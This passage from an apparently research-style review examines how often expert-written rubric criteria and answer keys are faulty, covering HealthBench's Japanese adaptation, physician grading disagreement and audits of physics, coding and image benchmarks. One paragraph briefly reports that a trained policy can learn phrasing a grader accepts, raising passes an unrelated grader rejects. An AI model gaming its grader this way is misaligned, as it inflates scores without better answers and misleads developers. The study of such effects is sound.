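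At least one of the two reviewers flagged 65 of the 1,020 criteria, or 6.4%. Most flags concerned the structure of a criterion (two requirements in one line, or a duplicate), its medical accuracy, unclear wording or the number of points. Only five concerned a foreign assumption that remained after the adaptation.

The two physician reviewers almost never objected to the same criterion. Both approved the same 93.6% of the criteria, and their raw agreement was 93.7%, so they both flagged only about one. When only one physician objects, the objection may be a matter of taste, or the other may have overlooked a real fault. The budget allowed each reviewer 15 minutes per conversation to read about 13 criteria and grade a model's answer against them. A third reviewer would probably have flagged more criteria, so the 6.4% that at least one reviewer flagged partly reflects the number of reviewers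 and the time they had.

The reviewers objected most often to the criteria closest to HealthBench's own text. They flagged 14.1% of the criteria where the specialist had kept the plain translation, compared with 5.0% where the specialist had adopted GPT-5.5's draft. The first group has only 149 criteria, of which they flagged about 21.

More than a third of the problems corrected during quality control came from the original HealthBench rubrics. These include the reversed sign and the contradictory points for changing a sertraline dose described earlier. A third of the 65 flagged criteria would be about 22, or 2% of the total. In a separate count, two language models sorted the differences between the plain translation and the final version by reason, and agreed that 58 criteria were general improvements unrelated to Japan. About 20 of these were medical corrections, also 2% of the total.

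Neither count includes the 18 criteria the team deleted, the 14 whose points it changed, or another 104 for which the language models disagreed on whether the change was a general improvement or something else. But Hisada and colleagues chose their conversations partly by how much adaptation they seemed to need, and they warn that the proportions do not apply to HealthBench as a whole.

PRBench checked its finance and law criteria in a similar way, asking independent experts whether they agreed with each one. In both checks, reviewers judged criteria that were already written, and it is easier to approve a plausible criterion than to work out what the rubric should have contained. High approval rates are therefore fairly weak evidence of soundness.

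### Criteria that are right in only one country

A criterion can be correct where its writer practices and wrong elsewhere. Of the 1,021 Japanese criteria that the language models sorted, 335, or about a third, had changed specifically to fit Japanese health care. American blood-pressure stages were replaced with those of the Japanese hypertension society. A criterion on temporarily replacing warfarin with another blood thinner now names a different form of heparin. For one cough syrup, the team had to change the criterion's logic as well as the product name, because the Japanese product has different ingredients and the translated criterion would have penalized an accurate statement about them.

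To measure how the adaptation affects scoring, Hisada and colleagues graded the same answers twice in the 44 cases where the conversation had not changed, once with the plainly translated criteria and once with the adapted ones. The verdict changed on 17.7% of the criteria with modified text. Since 7.3% of verdicts change even when the text is identical, the new wording accounts for roughly ten percentage points. The verdict changed on 25.5% of the criteria adapted to Japan and on 28.3% of those that the final reviewers had modified.

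The mean score of the 18 models rose by only 2.7 percentage points with the adapted rubrics, and the order of the models stayed much the same, but the scores of single answers could change far more. In the chest-pain conversation with the Brazilian emergency numbers, an answer by Claude Opus 5.5 advised calling Japan's ambulance number and not driving. It scored 0.51 with the translated rubric, which also deducted points for not suggesting that the patient take aspirin, and 0.84 with the adapted one, because four of the 25 verdicts changed.

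Whether a criterion is faulty therefore depends on the prompt as well as on its own wording. When developers translate expert rubrics to train a model in more languages, the share of faulty criteria could rise well above what an audit of the original found, although not to a third, since most of the adapted criteria produced the same verdict as before. These faults are also similar across prompts, so their effects on a policy add up.

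### Language models looking for defects

In *Are We Grading Properly?*, Dixit and Hosseini (2026) audited HealthBench Professional against a list of defects instead of guidelines. They used an earlier version of RIFT, the taxonomy by Aich and colleagues, which has eight kinds of failure. Four apply to single criteria. A criterion is "misaligned or rigid" if it grades the wrong objective, rests on a wrong assumption or is stricter than the prompt requires. It is "ungrounded" if it demands a factual check without giving the grader the facts, "subjective" if it relies on words such as "clear" without explaining them, and "non-atomic" if it bundles several requirements.

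Dixit and Hosseini gave each criterion to five language models and counted a defect when most of them reported it. The table compares the majority's result with that of GPT-5.4 alone.

| Defect | GPT-5.4 alone | Majority of five models |
|---|---|---|
| Misaligned or rigid | 65.4% | 55.9% |
| Ungrounded | 23.3% | 20.6% |
| Subjective | 40.7% | 16.4% |
| Non-atomic | 29.6% | 11.3% |
| Rubric lacks a criterion that the prompt implies (share of conversations) | 97.7% | 89.1% |

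By these figures, more than half of the criteria that physicians wrote have a serious defect, but the five models hardly agreed on which ones. Agreement is usually measured by κ (kappa), which is 0 when two judges agree no more often than chance would produce and 1 when they always agree. The average κ between pairs of models was between 0.08 and 0.30, depending on the kind of defect. But the same models reached 0.74 to 0.88 when they decided whether an answer met a criterion. Dixit and Hosseini therefore do not present the defect rates as true values, and no human experts had labeled the defects for comparison.

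An experiment by Aich and colleagues gives another reason for caution. They deliberately damaged copies of 60 expert-written rubrics from two benchmarks, GDPval (professional work products) and Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks), for instance by rewriting half of the criteria to test something the task never asked for. Including copies with other amounts of damage, this produced 720 faulty rubrics, each with a known defect. They showed Claude Opus 4.8 the 60 originals and the 480 copies with half of their criteria damaged, and asked it to name the defect or say there was none.

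Claude was right 56.7% of the time. It found every misaligned rubric, but only a third of the rubrics it called misaligned really were, with about 120 false alarms and 60 correct labels. It recognized only 18% of the undamaged rubrics as sound and never identified an ungrounded rubric. If other models also overuse the "misaligned" label, the 55.9% figure for "misaligned or rigid" is too high. However, the original rubrics may have had flaws, so some of the apparent false alarms could have been correct.

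Aich and colleagues did better with 17 numerical measurements of each rubric, such as how essential its criteria are and how much they overlap. A simple statistical classifier trained on these measurements identified the correct defect 75.0% of the time. However, it used the changes in the measurements from the undamaged original, which an auditor of a real rubric would not have. Its task also did not include detecting whether a rubric was faulty.

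The same paper examined whether experts distribute points sensibly. Five specialists simulated by GPT-5.5 voted on whether each criterion was essential to its task. The votes varied enough to compare with the points in 48 rubrics, and in 10 of those, the less essential criteria tended to carry more points. On average, an answer could fail one essential criterion and still keep up to 95% of the score. Human specialists might have voted differently, but if the result holds, misplaced points are a source of error in addition to faulty criteria.

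Missing criteria are the most common problem in the audit, affecting 89.1% of the conversations. This is unsurprising, since conversations have an average of two criteria and few medical questions have only two requirements. Hisada and colleagues mention the same limitation when they cite *When Rubrics Fail*, a study by Farrow and colleagues of hallucinations (invented facts) in medical answers. An answer that meets every criterion but recommends a drug that doesn't exist loses no points unless a criterion covers false statements in general.

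### What happens when bundled criteria are split

Dixit and Hosseini then tested whether one of the defects, bundling, changes scores. Suppose a criterion gives 6 points for mentioning at least one of three warning signs. An answer that mentions one sign gets the same 6 points as an answer that mentions all three. If each sign becomes a separate criterion worth 2 points, the first answer gets 2 and the second still gets 6. Splitting an "at least one of" criterion can lower an answer's score but never raise it. Splitting an "all of the following" criterion can raise a score but never lower it, because an answer that meets two of the three requirements gets 4 points instead of none.

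One audit split every "at least one of" and "all of the following" criterion in HealthBench Professional, left the rest of the rubrics unchanged, and had the same grader mark the same answers again. In the affected conversations, splitting the "at least one of" criteria lowered scores by 8 to 16 percentage points, depending on the models that answered and graded. Splitting the "all of the following" criteria raised scores by 19 points. A stricter or more lenient grader would have moved both in the same direction, so the cause must be how the criteria were built.

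Splitting the bundles had little effect on how models compared. Dixit and Hosseini had two graders mark six models on the same 512 conversations. With every bundle split, scores fell by 0.6 to 2.9 percentage points, and the ranking of the models did not change with either grader. On MentalHealthBench, a set of mental-health conversations, most scores rose, by up to 1.75 points, and the ranking again stayed the same. More than half of the "at least one of" criteria there are penalties, and splitting a penalty has the opposite effect on the score.

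The stable rankings are reassuring for comparing models, but they provide little evidence about training. A ranking averages over hundreds of conversations, and a flaw that lowers every model's score by about two points cancels out. In a GRPO group, the bundled criterion gives the same score to an answer with one warning sign and an answer with three, so it does not train the policy to produce the fuller one. After the split, the two scores differ by 4 points. For 52 of the 219 "at least one of" criteria that could be split automatically, the answer met exactly one of the options.

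Which version is better depends on what the expert wanted. If a clinician asks for an alternative to penicillin, one suitable drug is enough, and training a model to list three teaches it to pad its answers. Dixit and Hosseini likewise note that their test shows that a rubric's structure affects the score, but does not show whether the original structure was wrong. They did not test the other seven defects this way.

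### Finance, where the right answer expires

In finance, a criterion is often a number that is correct only up to a certain date. If a criterion requires a company's latest quarterly revenue, the next filing makes it wrong. BigFinanceBench fixes a date in each question so that the answer can't change. FrontierFinance proposes periodically rewriting its rubrics for newer dates, and Finance Agent Benchmark issues new releases. Fixing the date keeps old criteria correct, while the other two approaches require experts to redo much of the work.

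Lee, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *FinAutoRubric*, describe a system that writes such rubrics automatically and looks up every expected value in a source dated no later than the cutoff date. To evaluate it, they compared its rubrics with the expert rubrics in the three benchmarks. They note that the expert rubrics contain confirmed errors and cannot serve as the only standard, so they also asked three analysts to choose between the expert and generated rubrics for 45 questions without knowing which was which. Each analyst preferred the generated rubrics overall.

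This preference can't be translated into an error rate, because the analysts were choosing the rubric they would rather grade with, which depends on how detailed it is. One favored expert rubrics that score every intermediate step, while the other two objected to generated rubrics that score intermediate steps. The analysts also work at the company that developed the system. Their choices do bear on faulty criteria in FrontierFinance, where the expert rubrics list many facts that the question does not ask for and all three analysts rarely chose the expert's version. Many of these criteria are faulty by the definition used here because they go beyond the task, even if every fact in them is correct.

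### How large the faulty share is likely to be

The two best estimates of the share of medical criteria that are factually wrong or outdated are 2.8%, from the guideline comparison, and about 2%, from the medical corrections in the Japanese revision. The guideline figure would rise to at most about 6% if all of the model's mistakes went the same way, or to 9.6% if every criterion the guidelines don't cover were also unsound. At least one physician objected to 6.4% of the Japanese criteria, though often only to the wording or the points.

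In medicine, a reasonable range for e, the share of criteria that are faulty, is 2% to 10%. The lower end is based on counts of medical errors. The upper end allows for mistakes that the reviewers overlooked and for criteria that go beyond the task, which neither count was designed to find. In the simplified model of the previous section, with q = 0.3 and a policy that meets 98% of the sound criteria, faulty criteria account for 18% of the reward variance at e = 2%, 41% at 6% and 54% at 10%. Whether most of a strong model's training signal comes from experts' errors therefore depends on where in this range the true figure lies. Outdated finance rubrics, or medical rubrics translated for another country, could have error rates above 10%.

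The 55.9% of criteria that the language models flagged as misaligned or rigid does not belong in this range. If so many criteria were faulty, they would account for about half of the variance even for a policy that meets only 60% of the sound ones, and the problem would have little to do with how strong the model is. In HealthBench Professional, a majority of the models flagged about 634 of the 1,135 criteria, but the other audit found only 254 without a supporting passage in a guideline. At least 380 criteria, a third of the benchmark, were therefore flagged despite having medical support.

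A rubric criterion can be medically correct and still be contested. Suppose a clinician asks for the dose of a drug, and the rubric also gives points for naming the blood tests that the treatment requires. The guideline supports the tests, but a strict reader could object that the prompt did not ask about them. Many doctors would still prefer the answer that names the tests, and by their judgment the criterion is sound. Others would find the extra information unnecessary.

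A criterion with an outdated treatment threshold can still pass the language models' check if it is a single, clear requirement relevant to the prompt.

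## Physicians grading the same answers

Suppose a criterion gives 5 points for naming a blood-pressure threshold that a newer guideline has replaced. Two physicians will agree that an answer with the old threshold meets the criterion, even if both think the criterion is wrong. Conversely, both may want a criterion such as "explains the risks clearly" in the rubric but disagree about whether a particular answer is clear enough.

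Grading an answer against a criterion is different from judging whether the criterion is right, and most data on disagreement among physicians come from grading. These data can't reveal a wrong or outdated criterion, because physicians who apply it correctly will agree with each other.

### The HealthBench grades

Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, analyzed 60,896 verdicts by 186 physicians on HealthBench answers that more than one physician graded. The verdicts cover 29,511 cases, each a combination of a conversation, an answer and a criterion. Of these cases, 94.1% had exactly two graders and the rest had three to five. The physicians disagreed on 22.5% of the cases.

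About 77% of the verdicts were "met". Two physicians who gave "met" verdicts at that rate without reading the answers would disagree about 35% of the time. The observed disagreement rate is clearly lower, but it corresponds to a κ of a little under 0.4.

All of the verdicts concern 34 general criteria that HealthBench reuses across conversations, such as whether an answer sends an emergency to hospital. Kaul and Khurshid point out that physicians had already agreed the criterion was relevant to the conversation, so they disagreed only about whether the answer met it. Wrong doses and old thresholds are most likely to appear in criteria that an expert writes for a single conversation, but this set has no repeated grades for those criteria, which are the great majority. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) graded Google's AI-written search summaries with HealthBench rubrics, and 35,028 of the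 41,180 criteria were each specific to one conversation.

Having only two verdicts per case also makes the 22.5% hard to interpret. The same figure would result if 13% of physicians dissented on every case, or if physicians were evenly divided on 45% of the cases and unanimous on the rest. A majority vote would settle most disagreements in the first situation, where they are lapses or minority opinions, but it couldn't settle the even splits in the second. More graders per case can distinguish these situations. For *AcuityBench* (2026), five emergency physicians per case judged how urgently a patient needed care and could choose a boundary between two levels if both were defensible, yet 217 of the 667 cases stayed ambiguous.

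### Where the disagreement comes from

Borgohain and Mariathas first examined why some verdicts are "met" and others "not met", and divided the variance among the possible sources.

- The physician accounts for 2.4%. Some physicians are more lenient than others, but a typical physician's rate of "met" verdicts is only about 7 percentage points from the average.
- The criterion accounts for 15.8%. Some criteria are harder to meet, and a typical one is about 17 points from the average.
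- The remaining 81.8% depends on neither of these alone.

The 81.8% includes real differences between answers as well as disagreement between physicians, because the statistical model has no term for the answer. If one answer tells a patient to go to hospital and another does not, the difference between them counts toward the remainder even when two physicians agree completely about both. The disagreement rate can be used to roughly separate the two. When two physicians differ on 22% of cases, the variance within cases is half of that, 0.11, out of a total of 0.18. About 60% of the variance therefore comes from physicians who judge the same answer differently. Leniency explains only 2.4 points of this, so roughly 58 of the 81.8 points are disagreements over particular answers, and the other 23 or so are real differences between answers and conversations.

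Some of the 58 points may come from individual physicians grading inconsistently. No physician in the HealthBench data graded the same case twice, so the data can't show how much. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists who re-examined breast biopsies with atypia, a borderline abnormality, repeated their own diagnosis only 53% of the time.

They then tried to predict the disagreements. Knowing which of the 34 criteria was being graded explained only 3.6% to 6.9% of the variance. Disagreement was highest for criteria on asking the user for missing context (30.0%) and lowest for those on expressing uncertainty (19.2%). Medical specialty, the length of the answer and the wording of the criterion predicted very little. Removing the votes of the seven physicians who differed most from the average lowered the disagreement rate by 0.06 percentage points. The same criterion can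 be easy to apply to one answer and hard to apply to another, so a developer can't remove contested verdicts by deleting a few contested criteria, at least when the criteria are as carefully vetted as these.

Missing information was the most useful predictor. In 8,526 cases, physicians had already labeled the kind of uncertainty in the conversation through a separate group judgment.

| Uncertainty in the conversation | Cases | Physicians disagreed |
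|---|---|---|
| None | 2,730 | 13.2% |
| Only genuine medical ambiguity | 2,376 | 13.4% |
| Missing context or ambiguous phrasing | 3,420 | 28.0% |

The odds of disagreement (the share of cases with a split divided by the share without one) are 0.39 when information is missing and 0.15 when there is no uncertainty, an odds ratio of 2.55. For genuine medical ambiguity the ratio is 1.01, or no difference. Suppose a user asks whether ibuprofen is safe and doesn't mention age, pregnancy or kidney disease. A physician who imagines a healthy adult will accept a direct answer, while one who imagines a kidney patient will expect a question first. A more capable model can't remove this disagreement by knowing more medicine, but the person who writes the prompt can by adding the missing facts. This would help only modestly, since the uncertainty labels explain about 3.4% of the variation in disagreement.

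Grading an answer rarely requires physicians to settle open medical questions, so the ratio of 1.01 does not mean that they agree on those questions. Two physicians may prefer different treatments and still agree that an answer admits the evidence is mixed. Their disagreement would come up earlier, when someone has to decide which treatment the criterion should reward.

### Whether disputes fade as answers improve

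If physicians agree more about better answers, contested verdicts should become rarer as the policy improves. Borgohain and Mariathas found a pattern of this kind when they measured an answer's quality by the share of physicians' verdicts that were "met". In their fitted curve, disagreement is highest for middling answers and lower for the best and worst. Physicians disagreed on 38.5% of cases where the share was below one half and on 1.9% where it was above 94%.

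Part of this pattern is mechanical, because quality and disagreement are both calculated from the same verdicts. Suppose ten pairs of physicians grade an answer and 19 of their 20 verdicts are "met". The one "not met" splits one pair, so disagreement is 10%. If ten of the 20 verdicts are "met", all ten pairs could be split. By the same arithmetic, an answer with more than 94% "met" verdicts can't have more than 12% of its pairs split.

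To reduce this effect, Borgohain and Mariathas calculated each answer's quality without the case they were trying to predict. Quality then explained 3.0% of the variation, down from 8.3%. The remaining relationship is statistically clear but small, and they caution that some of it may still be mechanical.

A comparison between older and newer models also gives no sign that stronger answers have made grading easier. The answers in the HealthBench data come from models from 2025 or earlier. Hisada and colleagues had two physicians grade answers by three 2026 models, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6. The physicians disagreed on 24.4% of 911 verdicts, slightly more than the 22.5% in HealthBench. The comparison is loose because the physicians and the criteria were different, and most of the Japanese criteria were specific to one conversation.

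### Agreement and accuracy

OpenAI concluded that GPT-4.1, which grades HealthBench, agrees with physicians about as well as physicians agree with each other. In *Position*, Kaul and Khurshid examined this agreement in the 5,105 cases where two physicians and GPT-4.1 had each judged whether an answer contained factual errors.

| Physicians' verdicts | GPT-4.1: no errors | GPT-4.1: errors | Total |
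|---|---|---|---|
| Both found no errors | 3,175 | 221 | 3,396 |
| One found errors, the other did not | 1,050 | 208 | 1,258 |
| Both found errors | 246 | 205 | 451 |
| Total | 4,471 | 634 | 5,105 |

The physicians split on 1,258 cases, or about 25%. Nobody established independently which answers were accurate, so the agreement rates in the table are compatible with very different levels of accuracy. GPT-4.1 and both physicians gave the same verdict in 3,380 cases, or 66.2%, and Kaul and Khurshid assume that these verdicts are right. If GPT-4.1 is wrong in all the other cases, its accuracy is 66.2% and the physicians' is 87.6%. If it is right in all of them, its accuracy is 100% and the physicians' is 78.5%.

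These are extreme assumptions, and most readers would trust two physicians who agree. Even if the physicians are right whenever they agree, GPT-4.1's accuracy could be anywhere from 66% to 91%, depending on which physician is right in the 1,258 cases where they disagree. Under that assumption, GPT-4.1 also misses many errors, since it accepted 246 of the 451 answers in which both physicians found one.

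In the table, GPT-4.1 marked 634 answers as inaccurate. Both physicians agreed with it about 205 of them, only one agreed about 208, and neither saw an error in the remaining 221. Most answers pass this criterion, so it creates a reward difference mainly when the grader fails an answer, and both physicians agreed with only a third of those failures. These answers come from many conversations rather than one training group, so the proportions within a group could differ.

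Physicians' judgments that an answer contains errors are less reliable than their overall agreement suggests. When one physician finds an error, the other agrees only 42% of the time, compared with 84% when the first finds none.

A decline in disputes would therefore not be enough to reassure a developer, because disputes can become less common while their share of the remaining reward differences rises. In the table, at least one physician found an error in 1,709 answers, and 74% of these are disputed. If a better model avoided nine tenths of the errors that both physicians see and half of the statements they dispute, disagreement would fall from 25% of cases to 12%, but the disputed share of the criticized answers would rise to 93%. If the disputed statements disappeared faster than the clear errors, the share would fall instead. No study has measured which disappear faster, but clear errors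 seem more likely to, since a model can learn to avoid them from any competent source.

### Asking physicians about the criteria

The Japanese project collected both kinds of judgment from the same physicians. The next table shows their agreement alongside the agreement on factual accuracy in HealthBench.

| What two physicians judged | Share judged "met", "no errors" or "no issue" | Agreement | κ |
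|---|---|---|---|
| Whether an answer has factual errors (HealthBench) | 79% | 75.4% | 0.26 |
| Whether an answer meets a criterion (Japan) | 48% | 75.6% | 0.51 |
| Whether a criterion needs changing (Japan) | 97% | 93.7% | near 0 |

The first two rows have almost the same raw agreement but very different values of κ, because two physicians would agree by chance more often when 79% of verdicts are favorable than when verdicts are evenly divided. *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026) describes the same effect with weak models whose answers physicians mostly judged incorrect. Raw agreement was high, but agreement corrected for chance was lower.

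In the third row, κ is close to zero because the physicians approved nearly everything and almost never flagged the same criterion. Hisada and colleagues take the 93.7% as a sign that the edited criteria were good, not as a measure of how reliably physicians judge criteria. The same caution applies to the 93.9% approval rate in *PRBench*. Comparing 75.6% with 93.7% therefore doesn't show that physicians agree more about what belongs in a rubric than about whether an answer meets it.

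*ConRub-Med* (2026) asked two experts to judge 272 criteria from automatically generated rubrics for 17 medical questions. For each criterion, they were asked whether rewarding it would be "medically correct, safe, and non-misleading" and, separately, whether meeting it would materially improve the answer. The first question identifies criteria that are wrong, and the second identifies those that ask for something useless. The experts did not know which method had produced each criterion, and the analysis kept both opinions instead of settling their disagreements. Asking several specialists the same two questions about each of HealthBench's conversation-specific criteria would directly measure how many are contested.

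Some developers include such a check when they write the rubric. In *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026), seven specialists wrote the criteria, three other clinicians checked the evidence, and two independent reviewers decided disputed criteria. The wording had to match the strength of the evidence, with "suggestive of" for a weak link and "diagnostic of" for a firm one. The finished rubric does not show that any criteria were disputed.

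In *Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation* (2026), two clinicians wrote separate rubrics for the same case, and each picked the best and worst of several AI-written clinical notes. The researchers accepted a rubric only if the best note's lowest score in three rounds of automatic scoring was higher than the worst note's highest score. Passing this test shows that a rubric expresses its author's preferences, but a rubric based on an outdated belief would pass just as easily. Scoring one clinician's favorite note with the other's rubric would show how much the two disagree about the criteria.

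In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026), three psychiatrists rated 360 AI responses on eight qualities using a shared rubric. Their reliability was between 0.09 and 0.30, where 1 means all the variation in ratings comes from the responses. They disagreed most about suicide and self-harm. In interviews, each described a coherent clinical approach, but they differed on how much risk to accept and how directive a response should be.

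This is compatible with the finding that medical ambiguity does not increase disagreement in HealthBench. The psychiatrists were rating how good a response was, so each could apply their own standards, whereas a yes-or-no criterion already sets the standard. If one psychiatrist writes the criterion "gives the number of a crisis line in the first sentence", a colleague who would rather let the person talk first will still agree on whether a response meets it. Breaking an opinion into simple criteria can thus produce high agreement on grades while experts still disagree about what a good response is.

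### What a contested criterion rewards

When physicians disagree about whether a criterion belongs in the rubric, the policy learns the view of the physician who wrote the criterion. In the crisis-line example, every response that gives the number first gains points, and the colleague's objection never affects the reward. As with shared mistakes, if most of the recruited physicians hold a view, their rubrics consistently train the policy toward it, even if it is a minority view in the profession.

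When physicians disagree about a verdict, the grader decides. In the HealthBench cases on factual accuracy, GPT-4.1 accepted 83% of the answers on which the physicians split. An answer that one of two physicians considers false therefore usually gets the same reward as one that both consider correct, so training doesn't discourage the disputed statement. Other graders are stricter. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025), three language models judged a criterion satisfied in only 22% to 49% of the cases where human experts had.

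Two graders' scores for the same answer can differ by more than one grader's scores for a strong policy's different answers. When the two Japanese physicians graded the same answer with the same rubric, their scores differed by 0.235 on average. In the training groups that Chen, Jiang and colleagues measured, which used different rubrics, two answers' scores typically differed by about 0.08. Using one grader for all the answers removes the variation between graders but applies that grader's biases to every comparison, so a policy can learn the phrasing that the grader accepts. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), the share of physician-written criteria that a grader related to the training grader passed and an unrelated grader failed rose from 27.5% to about 45% after training.

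Clearer wording does not necessarily make graders agree more with physicians. *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) used a language model to rewrite the parts of a rubric on which five automatic judges disagreed most. On text summaries, the judges then agreed more with each other but no more with human annotators. On the HealthBench grades, neither kind of agreement improved convincingly.

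## Reviews of strong models' remaining failures on expert benchmarks

In several 2026 audits, researchers checked how many of strong models' apparent mistakes on benchmarks in physics, programming, image recognition and word meaning were really the models' own. These benchmarks all use answer keys, with either one accepted answer per question or one set of tests per programming task. The audits therefore test the failure version of the claim for answer keys, and apply to rubrics only by analogy.

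### Who was at fault

In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5.6-Sol, an OpenAI model, on 502 questions from four benchmarks, with up to five attempts per question on two of them and one attempt on the other two. The graders rejected every answer to 250 of the questions. PhD students in physics then read each of these 250 questions with its reference answer and one of the model's responses. They recorded a benchmark error if the question or the reference answer was defective, a grader error if the grader had rejected a correct answer, and a model error if the model was wrong.

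| Benchmark | Questions | All answers rejected | Benchmark error | Grader error | Model error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HLE-Physics | 202 | 98 | 86 | 4 | 8 |
| PHYBench | 100 | 56 | 13 | 40 | 3 |
| PRISM-Physics | 100 | 74 | 26 | 48 | 0 |
| UGPhysics | 100 | 22 | 18 | 3 | 1 |
| Total | 502 | 250 | 143 | 95 | 12 |

Of the model's apparent failures, 57% were due to benchmark errors, 38% to grader errors, and only 5% to the model itself. Most of the grader errors come from two benchmarks whose graders compare formulas by fixed rules. For example, when asked for the tension in a rope around three balls, the model answered P/(3√6) and got no credit because the reference answer was written in the equivalent form √6P/18.

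HLE-Physics is the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-written questions that test graduate-level knowledge. One of its questions asks for a ratio that can't be negative, but the reference answer is −√2 because the expert used the right formula and made a mistake in the last step. The model gave the correct answer, 2 − √2. A question in PRISM-Physics asks how long an electron takes to reach a detector but gives no distance or timing data.

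Ansari and colleagues also report a pooled figure of 63% (194 benchmark errors in 308 cases). This figure includes CMT-Benchmark and CritPt, two sets of advanced questions for which specialists reviewed every question they took on, whether or not the model had failed it. The 57% figure is therefore a better estimate of the share of failures due to benchmark errors.

Even the 57% depends on the reviewers' judgment. Two students independently reviewed 196 of the 250 questions and agreed on 71% of them, and a third student settled the 56 disagreements. In 34 of those, the first two both thought the model was right or excusable and differed only on whether to blame the question or the grader. But the students saw a preliminary review written by an AI, which may have influenced them. They counted a defective question as a benchmark error even if the model had reasoned badly about it, so the 5%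 for model errors is probably too low.

Programming tasks have a similar problem. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 real bug reports, and a model's fix for each has to pass hidden tests. In 2024, OpenAI had three software engineers screen each candidate task to remove unfair ones. In the six months to February 2026, the best score rose only from 74.9% to 80.9%, so OpenAI investigated why. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that at least six engineers reviewed each of the 138 problems that an earlier model, o3, had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. The engineers found serious flaws in 59.4% of these problems.

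Most of these flaws resemble rubric criteria that demand something the task does not require. In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests require implementation details that the description does not specify. For example, one set of tests fails unless the fix contains a function named `get_annotation`, a name that appears nowhere in the bug report. In another 18.8%, the tests check functionality that the description does not mention. One bug report describes a single fault in a mathematical routine, but the original programmer fixed three at once, and the tests check all three.

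Humanity's Last Exam has a longer history of corrections. Ansari and colleagues cite an audit in which the research organization FutureHouse concluded in July 2025 that about 30% of the exam's chemistry and biology answers were likely wrong. They also cite *HLE-Verified*, a 2026 revision that raised models' scores substantially. The physics questions that Ansari and colleagues tested in 2026 still had at least 86 defects.

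### From failed items to the whole benchmark

OpenAI's engineers audited the 138 of SWE-bench Verified's 500 problems that o3 did not solve consistently, and found flaws in 82 of them. That is 59.4% of the audited problems but 16.4% of the benchmark. Nobody audited the other 362 problems, so the audit implies that at least 16.4% of the benchmark is flawed. If a fifth of the unaudited problems are also flawed, the share is 31%.

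The same 82 flawed problems can make up a larger share of a stronger model's failures. A model that solves half of the benchmark fails 250 problems, and the flawed ones account for 33% of those failures if it fails them all. A model that scores 80.9% fails about 95 problems, and the flawed ones could account for up to 86%.

Philippov, Salman and colleagues (2026) found this effect with a much lower error rate in *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026*. They studied a task in which a system picks the dictionary sense of a word in a sentence, using 4,917 items whose labels another team had already corrected once. Eight variants of GPT-5.5 answered each item. Whenever at least six of them disputed the label, three lexicographers reviewed the item without knowing which sense was the existing label. If at least two chose the same sense, it became the new label. The lexicographers reviewed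 363 items and changed 211 labels, and the researchers removed 56 items that had no agreed answer. For example, the lexicographers changed the label for "week" in "the past week" from a period of seven days starting on a Sunday to any period of seven days.

The 211 changes affect 4.3% of the 4,861 remaining items. Correcting the labels lowered GPT-5.5's error rate on these items from 8.2% to 4.4% with the same answers, so 46% of its apparent errors were errors in the labels. The figure was 41% for Claude Fable 5 and 35% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. When 4.3% of items are faulty, the formula given earlier for the faulty share of failures predicts about 51% for a system that gets 95.6% of the sound items right and never matches a wrong label. GPT-5.5 comes closest to this prediction partly because its objections determined which labels the lexicographers checked.

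Mislabeled images also account for a larger share of image classifiers' mistakes as the classifiers improve. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (Guo, 2026) compares 66 classifiers on the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet, a standard object recognition benchmark. Annotators have relabeled these images from scratch and judged 11.1% of the original labels wrong. Mislabeled images account for 18% of the mistakes of AlexNet, an early classifier, and 42% of the mistakes of the most accurate of the 66. All 66 classifiers got the same 1,892 images wrong, and 61% of those with a clear verdict had a wrong label.

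Benchmark designers often deliberately select such images. ImageNet-Hard consists of images that one classifier could not recognize in any of 324 crops. When Guo scored 103 models on all of ImageNet-Hard, 42% to 48% of the five best models' errors were on images flagged as mislabeled. For about half of the benchmark, the flags come from the human relabeling. For the rest, an image was flagged only if two AI models agreed that its label was wrong, and in a check against one human annotator they missed about a third of the wrong labels.

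Two other corrections looked for flaws across a whole benchmark. SWE-bench Pro is a harder successor to SWE-bench Verified with 731 public tasks. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (July 2026) reported that an automated filter flagged 286 of them based on the tasks, their tests and models' attempts. AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 of the flagged tasks broken, while software engineers, five per task, judged 249 broken. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of SWE-bench Pro, which it had made only months earlier.

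FrontierMath is a collection of very difficult mathematics problems that expert mathematicians wrote and checked. In May 2026, Epoch AI announced in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. The following month, it replaced them with a version that addresses errors in 42% of the problems (*FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, 2026), though this figure may include errors that were not fatal. According to systems-analysis.ru, Epoch AI corrected 135 of the original 350 problems and removed 12.

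| Benchmark | Items reviewed | Flawed, share of those reviewed | Flawed, share of the whole set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word senses | 363 of 4,917, disputed by GPT-5.5 | 74% | at least 5% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 138 of 500, often failed by o3 | 59% | at least 16% |
| SWE-bench Pro (engineers) | 286 of 731, flagged by a filter | 87% | at least 34% |
| HLE-Physics | 98 of 202, always failed by GPT-5.6-Sol | 88% | at least 43% |
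| ImageNet validation set | all | 11% | 11% |
| FrontierMath | all | 42% | 42% |
| CMT-Benchmark | all | 60% | 60% |

About 5% of the word-sense items were flawed, which was enough to account for a third to a half of a strong system's failures. The other benchmarks have much higher error rates, so flawed items would probably account for a large share of even a weaker model's failures. A model that solved every HLE-Physics problem correctly but never matched a defective answer would score only 57%.

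### Flawed items that models pass

A model can receive credit on a flawed question. GPT-5.6-Sol was marked correct on 61% of its attempts on CMT-Benchmark before the specialists corrected it, although 30 of the 50 questions were defective. Even if the model answered all 20 sound questions correctly every time, it must have received credit on at least 35% of its attempts at the defective ones. For instance, it may have guessed an assumption that the question omitted, or made the same mistake as the reference answer.

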